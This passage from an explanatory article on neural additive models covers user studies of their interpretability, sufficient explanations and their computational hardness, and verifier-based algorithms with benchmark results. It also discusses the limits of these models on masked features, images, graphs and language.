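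Personalisation did not improve the insights, which scored an average of 1.82 out of 6 in the personalised group and 1.88 in the other, a difference that was not significant. Both groups rated the usefulness of their models at almost 6 on average, yet most insights only described the graphs. People may therefore feel they understand a GAM long before they can do much with it.

None of these three studies used a neural GAM. Hohman and colleagues tested splines, and the other two studies tested boosted trees. People probably tend to rationalise a NAM's curves too, because its graphs have the same form. The studies can't show whether people understand the bundle of blue lines from an ensemble of NAMs, or whether smooth neural curves make errors like the jump at 38 harder to notice.

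### Which features settle a decision?

Contributions split a prediction into parts, but people may want to know which feature values were enough to determine it. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values fix the decision, whatever values the other features take. The full set of features always qualifies, so researchers look for the smallest sufficient set.

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the contributions add up to at least zero:

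| Feature | Applicant's contribution | Lowest possible contribution | Possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Credit history | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Debts | 0.1 | −4.0 | 4.1 |

The applicant's total is 3.1. If income and credit history both took their worst values, the total would fall by 3.0 and the lender would still approve the loan. The applicant's level of debt is therefore a sufficient explanation by itself, even though it contributes least. Income and credit history together are not sufficient, because the worst level of debt would lower the total to −1.0. Most readers would conclude the opposite from a chart of contributions.

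In an additive model, finding the smallest set is simple once the drops are known. A program sorts the features by possible drop and frees them one at a time, smallest first, until the next one could reverse the decision. The features that remain are the explanation. The difficult part is finding the lowest point of each curve. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, proved how hard the whole task is for different kinds of curves:

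| Curves made from | Features with a short list of possible values | Features that vary continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Splines | efficient | efficient |
| Neural networks | efficient | hard |
| Boosted trees | efficient | hard |

"Efficient" means that computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model. "Hard" means that, in the worst case, every known algorithm takes exponentially longer as the model grows. With a short list of values, a program can try them all. For splines, it can use calculus to find the lowest point of each polynomial piece.

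For an unrestricted neural network, the problem belongs to an even harder class. A program may have to search all the sets of features and, for each set, all the values of the remaining features. With an additive model, the program can sort the features instead of searching the sets.

The "hard" entries matter less for the models people use in practice. A one-input network with layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units, as in a NAM, can have at most 65 × 65 × 33 = 139,425 straight pieces, so a program could find the exact minimum by checking the ends of every piece. A sum of single-feature trees changes only at its split points, which are even easier to check. The result therefore seems unlikely to matter for an ordinary EBM.

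Other kinds of explanation can be hard to compute even for splines. An auditor might want to prove that race can never change a decision. A flat race curve proves this immediately. If the curve isn't flat, race can change a decision only if some combination of the other features brings the total close enough to the cut-off, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz prove that this check is hard for all three kinds of curves when each feature takes values from a short list.

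For a numerical prediction with independent features, a feature's Shapley value, the quantity behind SHAP, is its curve's height minus the curve's average, so a centred graph already shows it. For a yes-or-no decision, exact Shapley values are at least as hard to compute as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, whichever kind of curve the model uses. Rounding the model's numbers can make the computation manageable if each feature has only a few possible values.

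### An algorithm for NAMs

In February 2026, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turned this idea into a practical algorithm. It uses a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. The other features can vary only within a chosen distance of their actual values, so the guarantee covers applicants similar to the one in question. The algorithm has two stages:

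1. For each feature network, use the verifier to narrow down the lowest contribution within the range, halving the uncertainty each time. Stop when the bounds are tight enough to rank the features by possible drop.
2. Search the ranked list for the shortest set that the verifier can confirm. Each check halves the list, so 24 features need about five checks instead of one for each of 16.8 million possible sets.

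The researchers compared it with a greedy method that tries to remove one feature at a time, either in a fixed order or in order of the model's sensitivity to each feature. The greedy method stops when it can't remove any single feature, but a different set of features may be smaller. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average computing time. HELOC is FICO's data on home-equity loans.

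| Dataset | New algorithm | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 407 s |
| HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new algorithm produced shorter explanations, although the greedy method's were nearly as short on the credit data when it used sensitivity. The new algorithm was also faster on two datasets but slower on HELOC, where an explanation took more than five minutes. A lender could wait that long for a disputed application, but probably not for every applicant.

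Replacing each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time to between five and seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on HELOC. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues attribute the failures to peaks and dips that fall between the samples. Analysts also draw a NAM's graphs by sampling, so a graph can look complete but miss a value that would reverse a decision. Tracing the network's straight pieces would avoid this and might also be faster than using a general-purpose verifier.

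### Interactions make the guarantee harder

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, published in November 2026, extends the question to neural models that combine features in pairs or larger groups. It proves that finding the smallest sufficient set can be as hard for these models as for an unrestricted network, even when group size has a small fixed limit.

When two heatmaps share a feature, a program can no longer find each term's worst case separately. Suppose one heatmap contributes −2 when x2 = 0 and +3 when x2 = 1, and another contributes +3 and −2 at the same values. The total is always 1, so changing x2 can't change the decision. But a program that added each heatmap's lowest value would get −4 and wrongly conclude that it could.

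The paper offers two ways around this. The first is to add up the separate worst cases anyway. Any set that passes this stricter test is sufficient, but it may include more features than necessary. The second is to use few interactions, so that the features fall into small groups with no interactions between groups. The program can then find the worst case for each group, and the result is the smallest possible set.

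The researchers tested both approaches on nine datasets. The table shows the results for COMPAS and HELOC, with explanation size as a percentage of all features.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | New method | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, all pairs | 0.674 | 50.6%, 26 s | 50.3%, 2,805 s | 39.9%, 1,806 s |
| COMPAS, few pairs | 0.680 | 19.7%, 40 s | 31.5%, 1,334 s | 23.7%, 168 s |
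| HELOC, all pairs | 0.725 | 38.4%, 910 s | 72.0%, 3,596 s | 77.5%, 3,600 s |
| HELOC, few pairs | 0.741 | 21.1%, 710 s | 55.2%, 2,991 s | 62.3%, 3,216 s |

With all pairs, the new method was much faster, but its stricter test made the COMPAS explanations longer than the best greedy ones. Some greedy run times average close to an hour, which suggests that a time limit stopped many runs early and made their explanations longer.

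The models with few pairs had shorter explanations and were at least as accurate as the models with all pairs on seven of the nine datasets. An analyst who needs guaranteed explanations may therefore lose little accuracy by limiting the interactions from the start.

These papers measure how large the explanations are and how long they take to compute, but they don't test whether a rejected applicant would find a sufficient set more useful than a list of contributions.

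### Curves over features that mean nothing

A guarantee about a set of features is useful only if people know what the features are. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that GAMs are interpretable only if their features are. For confidentiality, the dataset behind their card-fraud model gives only the time and amount of each transaction in their original form. The other features are principal components, which are weighted mixes of original features that the dataset does not identify.

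The NAM was very accurate on this dataset, but a reader who learns that the risk of fraud rises with the value of an unnamed component can't compare this with anything known about fraud. The results are evidence that NAMs can be highly accurate on large datasets, but not that they can be intelligible, although Agarwal and colleagues cite this dataset as a sign of both. Even the bank, which could look up the original variables behind each component, would have the same difficulty as a reader of ExNN's mixed features.

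### Images, graphs and language

Images have the same problem, because the brightness of one pixel means little by itself. Moving a handwritten digit slightly to the left changes many pixels but not the digit. Hüls, Perschewski and Stober (2025), in *INAM*, therefore have their model learn its own features:

1. The model learns up to 256 detectors, small patterns that it compares with every part of the image.
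2. It records the strongest match for each detector, wherever in the image it occurs.
3. A NAM turns each of these numbers into a contribution to every possible class, and adds up the contributions.

A reader can view a detector as a small picture and then read its curves. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one detector resembles an arch, and a strong match raises the scores for 2 and 3. Penalties during training encourage smooth patterns that don't duplicate each other.

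The model classified 99.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 93.9% for a linear model. On images of tumour tissue, it was about as accurate as an earlier method (87.3% and 87.4%). But on CIFAR-10, a dataset of varied colour photographs, it reached only 60.2%, while a standard deep network reached 93.6%. Hüls and colleagues conclude that the design works when the patterns in a dataset don't vary too much. Recording only the strongest match also discards how the parts of an object are arranged. With 256 detectors and ten classes, a reader has 2,560 curves to examine and still has to judge what each detector represents.

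For data in the form of a graph (a network of linked items), an additive model needs a readable way to include the links. A curve over an atom's charge has a clear meaning, for example, but a molecule's properties also depend on which atoms are linked. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach extended the approach to graphs in 2024 with the graph neural additive network.

Language depends even more on combinations. "Not good but bad" and "not bad but good" contain the same words, so a model that adds up one contribution per word gives them the same score. Adding a term for each pair of words would help with short phrases, but a 1,000-word text has 499,500 pairs, and the meaning of a sentence often depends on more than two words at once. Agarwal and colleagues leave language to future work.

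They do suggest using a NAM on top of features that another network has learned. For a language model, the final sum would then be readable, but the features would come from inside the black box, and someone would still have to work out what each one represents. Training a NAM to imitate a language model would not make the language model itself readable either, because the curves would exactly describe only the imitation.
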